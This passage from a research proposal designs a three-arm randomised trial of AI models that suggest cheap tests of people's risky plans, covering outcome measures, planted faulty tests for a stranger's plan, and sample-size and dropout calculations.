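An assistant could also change many decisions just by arguing well. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the test, the grader can ask users twice what they intend to do, first after they read the suggestion and then after they see the result, and credit the test only with changes between the two answers.

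### A trial of the whole idea

These grades apply to proposals. Finding out whether the proposals help anyone takes a randomised trial with people's own plans. Researchers could recruit people who ask an assistant for help with something they expect to commit to within two months, and that puts at least $1,000 of their own money at risk. Everyone would first say what they intended to do, how likely they thought it was to work and how much they could lose. The researchers would then assign each person at random to one of three arms:

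- the help they asked for
- the same help, plus a list of the plan's main risks
- the same help, plus the critical assumption and one cheap test of it, with a pass mark.

The risk list controls for the possibility that any benefit of the test over ordinary help comes from receiving a warning of any kind. All three arms should also use the same model and the same kind of interface. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Camuffo and others in which the choice between a guided "copilot" and a general chatbot determined whether people evaluated the system's output critically or passively delegated their thinking to it.

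| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Tests run | Share of people who finish any test before committing, with a receipt or a count as proof |
| Decisions changed | What people did, compared with what they said they would do |
| Errors accepted | Share of people who accept a faulty test that the assistant proposes for a stranger's plan |
| Good plans dropped | Results of a more accurate test, at the researchers' expense, on a random sample of the dropped plans |

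Researchers can't ethically plant errors in advice about people's own savings, so the errors concern a stranger's plan. The error could be a test question that everyone would answer "yes". Each person could also judge a sound test, so that researchers could see whether the third arm of the trial had made people reject good advice too.

The hardest outcome to measure is the dropping of a good plan, because a plan that nobody carries out has no result. Coali and colleagues could only compare how many projects survived in each group. Researchers could measure this outcome more directly by paying for further tests. If a cook gave up after the leaflets failed, they could rent a kitchen for two months and see whether households subscribed. That would cost thousands of dollars per plan, so they could afford it only for a small sample.

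Before starting, the researchers should write down which results would count against the idea. These would include people given a proposed test running no more tests than people given a risk list, or going ahead with their plans just as often after a failed test as after a passed one. The idea would also fail if people dropped so many good plans that they lost more than they saved by dropping bad ones.

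### How many people would it take?

Suppose half of the people who get ordinary help accept the faulty test, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40 percent. By the usual standards, they would want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80 percent *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If each person makes one judgment, the number of people needed in each arm is about

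(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² = 384

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to the 80 percent power, and the second bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. A slightly stricter version of the formula gives 388, so the trial needs about 390 people per arm, or 1,170 across the three arms. With 50 people per arm, about the size of Ghosh and colleagues' groups, the trial would have only about a 17 percent chance of detecting the fall.

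Other choices also change the required sample size. Comparing every arm with every other makes three comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for them raises the requirement from 390 to about 520 people per arm. Asking each person for three judgments lowers it from 390 to about 210, if one person's answers have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and the analysis allows for that correlation.

Using an AI judge to read the transcripts and decide who accepted the faulty test would add more work than it saves, because the trial would need many more people. On average, the difference the judge measures is the true difference multiplied by its net detection rate. With a rate of 0.3, a fall of 10 points would be measured as a fall of 3, and the trial would need more than 4,000 people per arm to detect it.

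People will also drop out. In the London trial, 44 percent of the founders had withdrawn by the eighth interview. Participants can judge the faulty test on the first day, but the researchers have to wait months to learn what people did about their own plans. With a dropout rate like London's, they would need to recruit nearly 700 people per arm to have 390 left.

Using the number of tests run as the measure could require a much larger trial. If 5 percent of people run a test after ordinary help and the assistant's suggestion raises that to 6 percent, detecting the difference takes about 8,200 people per arm. University researchers would struggle to find that many people who are about to sign a lease or make a similar commitment. A company with a popular assistant could probably find them among its own users, if enough agreed to take part.
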